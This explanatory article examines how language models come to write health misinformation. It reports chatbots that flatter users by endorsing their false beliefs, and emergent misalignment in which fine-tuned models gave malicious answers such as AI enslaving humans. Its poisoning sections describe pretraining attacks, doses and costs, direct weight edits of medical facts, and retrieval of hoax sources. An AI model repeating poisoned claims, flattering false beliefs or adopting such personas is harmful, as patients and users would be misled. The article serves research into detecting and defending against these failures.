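# Health and wellness misinformation written by language models

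## How does a language model come to write like a wellness expert?

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train them on a vast body of human writing, from which they learn the styles of doctors, nutritionists and wellness coaches, among others. They can write a false claim in those styles as easily as a true one. Researchers in medicine, computer science and psychology mainly study how models come to write false health claims, how often they do, who believes them and whether anyone is harmed.

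People were already using software to imitate wellness writing in 2018. On 28 February that year, according to Know Your Meme, the comedy group Botnik Studios announced Goob, a website parodying Gwyneth Paltrow's lifestyle brand Goop. *AI Attempts To Write Goop-Style Website* (Felton, 2018) reports that Botnik fed text from Goop's own site into its software to produce a predictive keyboard that suggested Goop-like words. Godnick, in *Can A.I. Be Funny?*, traced the idea to smartphone auto-fill. The software suggests likely next words, a person picks one, and the process repeats.

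Goob matched the cadence of wellness writing exactly. One of its health articles was titled "Listen to your body: your migraines are podcasts trying to be produced", and its parenting column recommended a tonic for parent and baby that would "detox your gut and mind" and was full of alcohol. The vocabulary is right, but the text is so absurd that nobody would take it for advice. Some of the absurdity was deliberate. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Heard the One About the Robot Comedian?* called Botnik's results weird by design, and the co-founder Jamie Brew told Downs, a writer for Vice, that the method combines human creativity with the computer. Because comedians were steering it, Goob is imperfect evidence of what software could do in 2018.

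Misinformation from present-day models is harder to recognize. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that these models make it easier to produce misinformation that is fluent, coherent and seemingly authoritative. A Goop-style article on migraine would now discuss magnesium, inflammation and stress in coherent paragraphs, and a reader would need to know something about migraine to find the false sentence.

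### Four questions about a health text

Discussions of this subject often conflate things that can vary independently. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, recommend judging separately whether a text is false, whether a machine wrote it, whether somebody meant to deceive, and whether the stated author is real.

Machine authorship, falsehood and deception often occur separately in health writing. A nurse who has a model draft a leaflet on hand-washing, then checks and signs it, has published a machine-written text that is true and honest, under a real name. An influencer who sincerely recommends a useless cleanse in her own words has published a false text without using a model or trying to deceive anyone. A site may also carry accurate advice but deceive readers by attributing it to an invented doctor.

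*Health misinformation* is a health claim that is false or misleading by the best evidence of its time, whatever the intent behind it. Baydili and colleagues exclude scientific uncertainty and honest disagreement among experts, which matters in nutrition, where both are common. *Health disinformation* is health misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive, and that intent always belongs to a person, not the model. Someone who shares the same claim in good faith is spreading misinformation, and Baydili and colleagues add that neither wide reach nor a commercial motive is enough to prove deceit.

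A *hallucination* is model output that no source supports, such as an invented clinical trial. It can appear without anyone intending it, but a person who knowingly presents the invented trial as evidence turns it into disinformation. *Pseudo-expert text* has the vocabulary, tone and citations of an expert but no expertise or checking behind it. It may be correct, by luck or because the training data were good on the point. Baydili and colleagues use a related term, "synthetic authority", for the credibility that comes from impersonating a real clinician or inventing one. Pseudo-expert text does not need a named person, because the prose itself makes it seem credible.

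### The marks of wellness writing

People were writing in the voice of a wellness expert long before language models existed. Wellness pseudoscience consists of claims about diet, supplements, detoxes or healing that use the language of science without its evidence. In *I Reviewed All 161 of Goop's Wellness Products for Pseudoscience* (2018), the physician Jen Gunter counted a product as pseudoscience if there was scientific evidence against using it, or if it had no biologically plausible idea behind it. She classed misuse of the word "toxin" to sell an otherwise harmless product separately, as misleading advertising.

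For *Nutrition in the Influencer Era* (November 2026), Shine and Minehan collected 37,364 nutrition posts that 100 popular influencers had published on Instagram and TikTok between March 2024 and March 2025. They classified 785 of a random sample of 1,000 posts as misinformation. They could verify nutrition qualifications for only 24 of the 100 influencers. Many of the others cited certificates from commercial or unaccredited programmes that no recognised professional body regulates.

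Shine and Minehan sorted the misleading posts into five themes: fearmongering, healthism (roughly, treating health as a moral duty), absolutist ideology, insufficient information, and product promotion. *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* (Dupré, 2026) gives examples of the language. Influencers call ingredients "toxic" or "bioengineered trash" and tell viewers that powerful people have lied to them. One influencer promoted apricot seeds as a cancer cure that "they" want people to fear, but the seeds do not treat cancer and contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. The influencers' job titles range from "holistic nutritionist" to "cancer coach". When posts cite evidence, it is often an old study, research that has not been peer reviewed, or an opinion piece from an activist group.

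Of the 100 influencers, 76 promoted supplements, 71 promoted food items, 63 promoted their own books, and 46 sold advice. Most of the product posts were not disclosed as advertisements.

The 78.5% figure needs care because it describes the accounts with the widest reach on two platforms, and the "insufficient information" category is broad enough that it can include posts that only leave out what a reader would need. Other samples look better. In *Unravelling the truth*, Nguyen, Testa and colleagues examined popular naturopathic influencers on Instagram and found high-quality evidence behind around half of the posts that made health claims. *#Fail*, a content analysis of influential Australian Instagram accounts, reports that posts by dietitians and nutritionists were more accurate, while posts by brands and posts about supplements were less accurate. Wellness writing is hard to learn from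 partly because the same person gives sound advice about vegetables and unsound advice about liver cleanses in the same tone.

Nearly all of these marks are matters of wording, so a text predictor can reproduce them. It can supply the alarm, the credential and the selectively chosen study, but someone else has to supply the product. It is not known whether any of these posts ended up in a model's training data, and more than 80% of them were videos. But the same style is also common in blogs, shops, newsletters and self-help books.

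### Learning to predict the next word

The first and largest stage of a model's training is *pretraining*. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, compares its guess with the token that the human writer actually put there, and shifts its internal numbers a little so that the real token would have been likelier. It does this over an enormous body of text. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

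L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on all the tokens before it. The higher the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually appear, the lower the loss. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6.

The loss formula depends only on the text and the probabilities the model gives it, not on whether the text is true. The model therefore learns to give a false sentence that people write often a higher probability than a true sentence that nobody writes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why probability should closely match frequency. If a model's probabilities for the texts it rates as likely were all a bit too high, scaling them down would lower the loss, so further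 training could improve the model. When no such rescaling lowers the loss, the model is calibrated in the limited sense that it gives likely-looking text about as much probability as such text has in the training data.

Modern language models differ from older predictors in how much of the preceding text they can use. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, the dominant type in the 1980s and 1990s, which used only the previous two words. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. A modern model takes in thousands of words at once, so it can keep a supplement's name, supposed mechanism and dose consistent over several pages. That consistency is much of what Goob lacked.

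*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Researchers often call this later stage post-training, and it includes methods that reward answers people prefer. *Retrieval* means looking up documents, often by web search, while answering. It adds the documents to the text that the model is continuing, without changing the model itself.

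### A worked example with a juice

Take an invented and harmless claim. Suppose the training data contain 100 passages with the words "This green juice". In 80 of them the sentence goes on "detoxifies the liver", and in the other 20 it goes on "does nothing for the liver". Let q be the probability that the model gives to the detox continuation. Its average loss over the 100 passages is

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

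and this is smallest at q = 0.8, where it comes to about 0.50. A model that leaned the other way and gave the detox claim only 0.2 would have a loss of 1.33. One that had somehow worked out the truth, and gave the claim 0.01, would have a loss of 3.69, more than seven times that of the model that copies the crowd. Training would push it back towards 0.8. (The continuation is several tokens long, but the choice falls at the first one. After "detoxifies", the words "the liver" are nearly certain, and the product stays at about 0.8.)

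When a false claim has an 80% majority in the training data, how often users see it depends on how the software chooses each token. The claim appears in about four answers out of five if the software samples from the model's probabilities, and in every answer if it always takes the most likely token.

If 80 of 100 training passages about a green juice say that it "detoxifies the liver", a predictor that counts how often each continuation appears gives that claim a probability of 0.8. Adding 100 passages that say the juice "does nothing for the liver" lowers the probability to 0.4, because the claim now appears in 80 of 200. Lowering it to 0.1 would take 700 such passages, since 80 is a tenth of 800. The wording of the corrections also matters. If the 100 added passages are instead debunking articles that open with "Myth: This green juice detoxifies the liver", the claim follows "This green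 juice" in 180 of 200 passages. A predictor that uses only the last few words would then give the claim a probability of 0.9. A modern model can use more of the preceding text, including the word "Myth", to tell the two kinds of passage apart.

Changing the prompt can also change the probability of the detox claim, even when the training data and the model's weights stay the same. Suppose 80 of the original 100 passages come from wellness blogs, of which 78 make the claim, and 20 come from sceptical columns, of which 2 make it (perhaps while quoting an advertisement). If the prompt doesn't indicate the type of source, the model gives the claim a probability of 0.8. If the prompt opens like a wellness blog, the probability is 78 out of 80, or about 0.98. If it opens like a sceptical column, the probability is 2 out of 20, or 0.1.

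Real models do not simply reproduce the frequencies in their training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would put half of its probability on the correct solution. When the wrong solutions contained random slips, the correct one received 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), while three smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the correct one received between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall below half to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Training therefore filtered out some of the random error but none of the systematic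 error, with one unexplained exception in which the correct solution received 55.6% against a false rule of a different construction.

Detox doctrine looks much more like the consistent rule than the random slip. The same few premises (toxins build up, and the body needs help to clear them) produce the claims for juices, teas and foot baths. Krestnikov worked with mathematics and did not test health claims, but if the result carries over, the doctrine's coherence helps to preserve it in a model, beyond the effect of how often people repeat it.

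The sceptical prompt also has limits. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 machine-written documents that all supported a single false fact. The documents took the form of academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and were mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The researchers then told the model that somebody had just fine-tuned it on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the rate of false answers only slightly, except for some of the most blatant falsehoods. A sceptical prompt helps in the juice example because the training text ties a sceptical voice to a different claim, but when every voice makes the same claim, the prompt has little to select.

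### Why the voice brings the claim with it

A language model's training loss does not separate how a sentence sounds from what it asserts. Both are patterns in the order of tokens, and if they occur together in the data, the model learns them together. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) develops this into a hypothesis. Text on the internet comes from many sources, some mostly accurate and others not, and the sources in each group share features such as formality. Joshi and colleagues call this shared profile a persona. To predict well, a model should work out from the text so far which kind of source is writing, and continue as that source would.

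The paper offers two main pieces of evidence from a real model, Alpaca. First, a simple classifier could predict whether the model's answer would be truthful from its internal state while it processed the question. The classifier scored about 65% on a standard accuracy measure, which is better than guessing but far from certain. The second result, from fine-tuning, is more striking. Before fine-tuning, 39% of the model's answers to a set of misconception questions were truthful. This rose to 74% after fine-tuning on true answers to other, factually unrelated questions, and fell to 10% after fine-tuning on false answers. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary trivia did not raise it above 39%. Learning a fact about blood types doesn't help a model answer a question about the climate, so what carried over must have been more general, something like a disposition to answer as a reliable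 source would.

Joshi and colleagues leave open whether such a persona tracks truth or only the surface features that usually go with it. That question is central to pseudo-expert text, which has those features without the truth.

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to worry that language models favor claims because of the style they are written in. The researchers invented 1,000 people, wrote conflicting biographies of each in different styles, fine-tuned models on both versions and checked which version the models gave a higher probability. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, the newspaper style had the higher probability in 60.7% of comparisons with the social-media style, the scientific report in 61.8% of comparisons with the novel, and correct spelling in 59.5% of comparisons with bad spelling. In Pythia-6.9B, the figure for newspapers over social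 media was 77.3%, and within the Pythia family the preference grew with model size.

One explanation for why language models favor claims written formally is that formal texts tend to agree with the rest of the training data, so formality becomes a sign of reliability. Researchers created the same preference for made-up newspapers by making those papers agree with the majority. In health, this preference should help on the whole, because medical journals and public agencies write formally. But it also gives a false claim written like a trial report an edge over a correction in chatty prose. The edge was modest in most of these tests, which covered fictitious people's birthplaces and employers, so we can only guess how large it would be for claims about supplements.

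### References with nothing behind them

Citations are the clearest example of a model learning form better than content. A medical reference has surnames, a year, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers, in a fixed order. That pattern occurs millions of times in training text, so a model learns it thoroughly, but any particular reference may occur only a handful of times. Where a reference would usually appear, the model fills each slot with something likely, such as a surname common in the field, a title with the right words in it, or a journal that publishes similar work. It does this without looking up an article, so the finished reference may not match any real one.

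*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) opens with this problem of references to non-existent article titles, and derives statistical lower limits on how often it must happen. It concludes that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions, because prediction and generation have different requirements. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest a title that is only plausible, but a chatbot that cites a title as evidence needs one that exists.

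Kalai and colleagues extend the result. A pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, which it cannot infer from one another, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors, and false text should only add to the total. They illustrate this with the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Three chatbots without web search gave three different titles, each with a year and a university. All three sounded like machine learning dissertations, but none had the right title or year. The details of an obscure nutrition trial are much the same kind of fact, and several teams have measured how often chatbots fabricate references in health answers.

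### Imitative falsehoods, and what later training changed

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the first widely used test of this. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, and some people answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues wrote them to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training data. These falsehoods differ from multiplication errors, which better learning would fix. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, and it answered a question about cracking one's knuckles with a warning about arthritis.

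The best of the 2021 models was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. This reverses the usual pattern, but it is consistent with the juice example, since a model that is better at predicting human text is also better at predicting human errors. To check whether odd phrasing caused the result, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia. Larger models did better on those versions.

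The largest GPT-3 was truthful about 20% of the time with the standard question-and-answer prompt, 58% with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, and about 12% with one that encouraged falsehood. Much of the improvement under the truthfulness prompt came from answers like "I have no comment", which counted as truthful, and only 21% of the answers under that prompt were both true and informative. The scores also overstate how untruthful the models were in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues had removed many of the questions that GPT-3 consistently got right.

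These results describe older models that had learned to predict text but had little or no training in how to answer. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve truthfulness more than increasing model size would, and they were right about popular misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces errors that models copy from their data, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Famous myths are the easiest errors to fix, because many people have written down the correction and developers know to check for these myths.

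Post-training has done less to reduce confident guessing, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the benchmarks used to evaluate models. Of ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores one point but a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, guessing is the best policy however weak the evidence, and developers who tune their models to such tests get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. Questions about drug doses look like an obvious place for such a threshold.

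Post-training changes the voice a language model uses by default, but it does not erase the wellness voice. A model that can write a parody of Goop, or explain to a worried customer what a detox seller is likely to claim, must still encode the statistical patterns in how detox sellers write.

Retrieval can also lead a model to write like a wellness expert. Lin and colleagues recommended retrieval in 2021 on the condition that models avoid unreliable sources, and Wei and colleagues warn that planted documents can mislead a system that answers from what it retrieves. Honest but mistaken pages can mislead it too. When the search tool places a wellness article before the question, the article affects the model much as the blog-style opening did in the juice example. People who build a chatbot on an archive of alternative medicine give it that kind of opening for every question.

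## What happens when a model is trained on false health text?

Mike Adams, who founded the American website Natural News, has built at least two chatbots on an archive of that kind. Researchers have mixed false medical text into training data, posted papers about a disease that doesn't exist, and fine-tuned models on bad health advice. Whether a falsehood enters through pretraining, fine-tuning or retrieval affects how far the damage spreads and who can undo it. A company can remove a bad page from its search tool without changing the model, but pretraining spreads a page's influence over billions of parameters, and nobody can remove it by hand.

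### Neo-LLM and Enoch

Adams announced his project in December 2023. *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), a post by the surgeon David Gorski on the blog Respectful Insolence, quotes the announcement. Adams said that his team had gathered millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors, on topics such as herbs, nutrition and alternative medicine. He promised to release a free chatbot by the end of March 2024. People could run it on their own computers, avoiding what he calls censorship by technology firms, governments and drug companies. According to Gorski, Adams also wanted to make Google "utterly worthless" for health searches.

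The first product, Neo-LLM, came out in 2024, according to Kremidas-Courtney's *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate* (2026). Much of the later coverage draws on a June 2025 report by the Australian news site Crikey. Crikey found that Neo-LLM's maker trained it on over 100,000 Natural News articles, according to Tangermann's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions*. VICE quotes Adams calling the training material the largest curated collection of content that is "typically censored or missing from search engines and other LLMs".

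Enoch came out in early July 2025. Adams said on the Telegram channel of Brighteon, his media company, that it cost around $2 million. He called Enoch the only AI engine in the world that tells the truth about covid, vaccines and several political subjects, and he called ChatGPT a tool of the CIA. In October, Brighteon (2025) announced a second version with "coaches" on wellness and finance. By November 2026, the navigation bar above Natural News' *There Is No Rogue AI* (2026) linked to a service called BrightAnswers.ai, which may be Enoch under a new name.

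The falsehoods in these chatbots almost certainly came from fine-tuning. Adams said in 2023 that he would build on open-source systems, and the Natural News archive is too small to train a capable chatbot from scratch. If an article runs to about 1,000 tokens, 100,000 articles contain 100 million tokens. Meta trained LLaMA 2 on 2 trillion, which is 20,000 times as many. Fine-tuning on an archive of this size can still substantially change what an existing chatbot writes. Retrieval from the same archive may also contribute.

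This arithmetic weakens one of Gorski's objections, that a few million documents make a small dataset next to the 570 gigabytes of text behind the original ChatGPT. That would be a serious problem for pretraining, but fine-tuning needs far less text. Slocum and colleagues, for example, used only 40,000 documents to plant a false fact.

Gorski's other objections hold up better. A chatbot depends on the material its maker gives it, and Adams chose that material from a body of work that Gorski has spent two decades criticising. Gorski also argued that Adams's purpose is to sell products and that the talk of open knowledge is a cover. Kremidas-Courtney worries less that Neo-LLM invents claims than that it agrees with its users, saying that it elaborates on their false beliefs, never corrects them, and helps people draft petitions against vaccines.

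Adams's own sample answers, which he chose to advertise Enoch, are the most direct evidence of how it behaves. In one, a user asks how to make a medicinal tincture from fresh rosemary. Enoch gives seven steps, including a ratio of herb to alcohol, a steeping time and a dose of 2 to 5 millilitres three times a day. It doesn't mention what the tincture is supposed to treat or who should avoid it. It also calls for 4 to 6 grams of rosemary, then uses 50 grams in an example two steps later. The answer is clearly pseudo-expert text, because the dose looks as if it came from testing but there is no sign that anyone tested it. None of the advice is dangerous in itself, and much of it may be ordinary herbalist practice.

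In another sample, Enoch was asked to explain in detail why climate change is a "junk science hoax". Its answer, which Brighteon published with approval, begins by agreeing that it is one. A chatbot that accepted the premise of a question about vaccines in the same way would be doing what Kremidas-Courtney describes. But one hand-picked answer can't establish how often that happens, and a model fine-tuned on an archive may keep much of what it learned before. Adams also announced that Enoch had beaten ChatGPT and Grok on "reality-based scoring". That is his own test, and if he decides which answers count as reality, a high score measures agreement with him.

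No one seems to have published an independent test of either chatbot's accuracy, and there is little evidence about how much people use them. Tangermann reports that the number of downloads is unclear and that promotional videos had drawn tens of thousands of views, but viewers may not have used the chatbots or followed their advice. Kremidas-Courtney says Neo-LLM is gaining traction on fringe platforms but gives no figure.

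Gorski treats the commercial motive as nearly decisive, but someone who sells supplements can also sincerely believe that vaccines are poison. The output is disinformation in the strict sense only if Adams means to deceive people.

### Poison in the pretraining data

Data poisoning means placing false text in a model's training data so that the model learns it. Adams tells people what his chatbots are for, but users of a poisoned model would have no such warning. In January 2025, Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues at New York University published the best-known medical experiment on data poisoning in *Nature Medicine*.

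The researchers worked with The Pile, a large public collection of text that many developers have used for pretraining. TechSpot describes the method. They picked 20 topics from each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and found over 14 million references to the 60 topics, in about 4.5% of the collection's documents. They had GPT-3.5 write medical misinformation that appeared to be of high quality, and made altered copies of The Pile in which this text replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the fields. They then trained models on the copies, so the misinformation entered during pretraining. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, loosely describes the researchers as injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. Those are finished models belonging to OpenAI and Meta, and TechSpot mentions LLaMA 2 only in a projection of what an attack on a larger model would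 cost.

The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted. The team then reduced the amount of false text to find the smallest share that still had an effect. When it made up 0.001% of the training data, or one part in 100,000, over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different figure for the same amount, a rise of 4.8% in harmful completions. Even a model trained on the unaltered Pile gets some medicine wrong, so only the rise, not the 7% share of answers, can count as an effect of the false text.

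False text that makes up 0.001% of all the training data can be a much larger share of the training data on one subject. If 60 topics take up 4.5% of the documents, an average topic takes up 0.075%. If all the false text were about one average topic, it would make up about 1.3% of the writing on that topic (0.001 divided by 0.075), or one page in 75. That is still far below the 80% majority in the juice example, so frequency alone doesn't explain the result very well. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Krestnikov suggest that the articles' polished style may have contributed, and so may their consistency, if they agreed with one another.

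The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, at the same dose, would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for under $100. LLaMA 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 20 million, so each article would be 500 tokens long and cost less than a quarter of a cent. The estimate covers only writing the articles, not getting them past any filters and into a company's training data. The experiment did not test that step, because the researchers edited their own copies of The Pile.

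The number of planted documents may be a better measure than their percentage of the training data. Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) describes work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models of different sizes. Larger models are trained on more text, so if a fixed number of documents is enough, an attacker needs a smaller share of the data as models grow. However, the attack in that study taught models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Almost nothing else in the training data conflicts with that behavior, whereas a false claim about insulin conflicts with everything true that people have written about insulin. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 articles can make any model say a drug is safe.

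The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, so the standard tests did not catch the damage. Benchmarks of this type mostly set multiple-choice exam questions, and they can miss poison for two reasons. First, only a few questions may touch a poisoned topic. Suppose that 10 questions in a 1,000-question exam do, and that the poison makes the model get five more of them wrong. Its score drops by half a percentage point. For a model that scores around 50%, chance alone moves a result on 1,000 questions by about 1.6 points either way, so the drop can't be distinguished from chance. Second, a model that picks the right option from a list may still volunteer a false claim in answer to an open question, and an exam of this kind contains no open questions.

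*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a 2025 study, found that benchmarks can also fail to detect a different kind of tampering. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a commercial model, on poisoned medical data, and the model's scores on medical benchmarks stayed about the same. A hospital that chooses a model by its benchmark scores would learn little about either kind of tampering.

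TechSpot reports that careful prompting and further instruction training did little to repair the poisoned models, but a separate program caught 91.9% of their harmful answers by checking them against a knowledge graph.

Alber, Oermann and colleagues also discuss "incidental" poisoning, meaning the health misinformation that is already on the web and that nobody put there to fool a model. Even PubMed, the main index of medical research, contains treatments that later evidence has overturned. The clean models in the experiment were trained on the unaltered Pile, which already contained ordinary web misinformation, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more, in a concentrated form that nobody had rebutted. The finding that one part in 100,000 does harm therefore doesn't show that every model is badly poisoned, even if the web holds more than that. Real wellness claims are scattered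 and contradict one another, and many are debunked elsewhere in the same data. Their effect per page could be smaller or larger, and measuring it would require a model trained on web text with the misinformation removed.

### Changing one fact inside a finished model

A falsehood can also enter a model through direct changes to its weights, a method separate from the three routes. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), the researchers altered about 1.1% of a trained model's weights to make it complete one medical statement wrongly. They tried this with 1,025 false biomedical statements. On average, the edits lowered the probability of the correct completion and sharply raised that of the false one.

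The change persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, and it also appeared in free-text answers to related questions. After one such edit, an older open model called GPT-J consistently said in different contexts that nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had absorbed the false fact rather than just repeating the wording of the attack.

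The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text (the exponential of the average loss per token), did not change, so it would not have revealed the problem. In a further test on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the researchers inserted 1,048 false statements that they had written to match questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The altered model gave a different answer from the original on 36% of the questions. Some of these new answers may have been correct, since the original model also made mistakes. The other 64% of answers stayed the same, even though each question had a false statement aimed at it.

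This attack requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Gemini. Han and colleagues had hospitals in mind, which often prefer open models for privacy and may download one that a stranger has modified. The models they tested are now old, and the result is mainly useful for showing that a single medical fact in a model can be changed without affecting any general measure of its quality.

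### Bixonimania

Alber's and Han's teams worked on their own models, which no patient ever used. The bixonimania case involved commercial chatbots that anyone could use. Stokel-Walker reported it in the April 2026 *Nature* article *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to find out whether chatbots would repeat the misinformation. It supposedly discolours the skin around the eyes of people who look at screens too much. She chose the name so that clinicians would recognise it as fake, because "mania" is a psychiatric term that would not be used for an eye condition. Two blog posts about bixonimania appeared in mid-March 2024, followed by two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) in late April and early May. The preprints had an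 invented lead author at an invented university. Both included thanks to a colleague at Starfleet Academy, and one included a statement that the whole paper was made up.

By mid-April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light and recommending a visit to an eye doctor. Later that month Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000. Some of these answers were replies to questions that named the condition, and others were replies to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. An article in the medical journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints as if it were real, and the journal retracted the article in 2026.

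Web search is by far the most likely explanation for the answers Copilot and Gemini gave in April 2024. They gave those answers about a month after the first blog posts and before either preprint existed, so the answers cannot have come from the papers. A month is also very little time for a company to collect new text, pretrain a model on it, tune the model and release it, whereas a chatbot with a search tool can find a new page within days. Since almost nobody else had written about bixonimania, a search for the word would have returned little besides the hoax.

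That explanation is only the most likely one, because nobody put the same question to the same model with its search tool on and off, a comparison that would settle the matter. A third possibility is that a model had nothing about bixonimania in its training data or search results. When asked what bixonimania is, it may generate a plausible definition because the question implies that the condition exists, much as chatbots generate plausible references. That would explain a vague answer better than one that mentions blue light. Answers from 2025 or later are even harder to interpret. By then the blog posts and preprints had been online long enough to have entered the pretraining data of newer models, and the companies do not publish that data in a form that outsiders could check. Since the hoax became news, many web pages have also explained it, so a model that now calls the condition fictitious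 may be repeating that coverage.

Bixonimania is therefore poor evidence that planted papers corrupt what a model has learned. It does show that search tools can pass on a source that a careful reader would have rejected after reading the acknowledgements. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review from August 2026, argues that when medical tools retrieve documents, the material they take in while answering is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. The review discusses hostile instructions hidden in documents rather than hoax diseases, but both reach the model through the documents that the tool retrieves.

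### When bad health advice changes more than health answers

In Alber and Oermann's experiment, the models got worse even on medical topics that nobody had poisoned. In fine-tuning experiments, the damage has spread much further, and models trained on wrong answers about health or car repair have given malicious answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

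*Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reported in February 2025 that training a model on a narrow harmful task can also make its answers to unrelated questions harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. Science Media Centre's *Large Language Models (LLMs)* was still listing expert reactions to research on this kind of spread in January 2026.

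In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why training a model on wrong answers in one field can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned models on incorrect advice in several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, using either obvious errors or errors subtle enough to sound reasonable. Both kinds caused the misbehavior, and the subtle errors had a slightly larger effect. Models that had never had safety training also misbehaved, so weakened safeguards cannot be the only cause.

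The result about subtle errors is especially worrying for health text. A developer who screens training examples will probably remove an answer that recommends drinking bleach, but is much more likely to leave in one that gets a drug interaction slightly wrong while sounding like a careful pharmacist.

The team's explanation is close to the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to write as a character who would give such advice, and so to show that character's other habits too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at 999 to 1 that the text comes from a well-meaning adviser rather than a malicious one, and that the malicious adviser is ten times as likely to write any given piece of bad advice. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so after three examples they are 1,000 to 999, or about even. Real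 fine-tuning adjusts parameters slightly over thousands of examples and does not apply this rule explicitly, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

This picture may help explain why subtle errors are worse. A wrong answer that otherwise looks competent seems more likely to come from someone who knows it is wrong, whereas an absurd answer could come from someone joking or ignorant. This is a guess, though, and the difference that Wang and colleagues measured was small.

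This study stands out for its evidence from inside the models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. The one with the strongest influence on misbehaviour is, in ordinary text, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they artificially increased its activity in a normal model, the model gave misaligned answers. Reducing it in a misaligned model made such answers rarer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change as a result. References to taking on a "bad boy" persona even appeared in the working that some reasoning models write out before they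 answer.

The feature does not prove that a model contains anything like a character. People named it after reading the passages that activate it, and other features contributed too. The account also doesn't fully explain why a model picks up a general bad persona when a narrower lesson, "give wrong answers about health", would fit the training examples just as well. One plausible answer is that the bad persona already exists in the model after pretraining, so adopting it takes less change than building a new, oddly specific habit.

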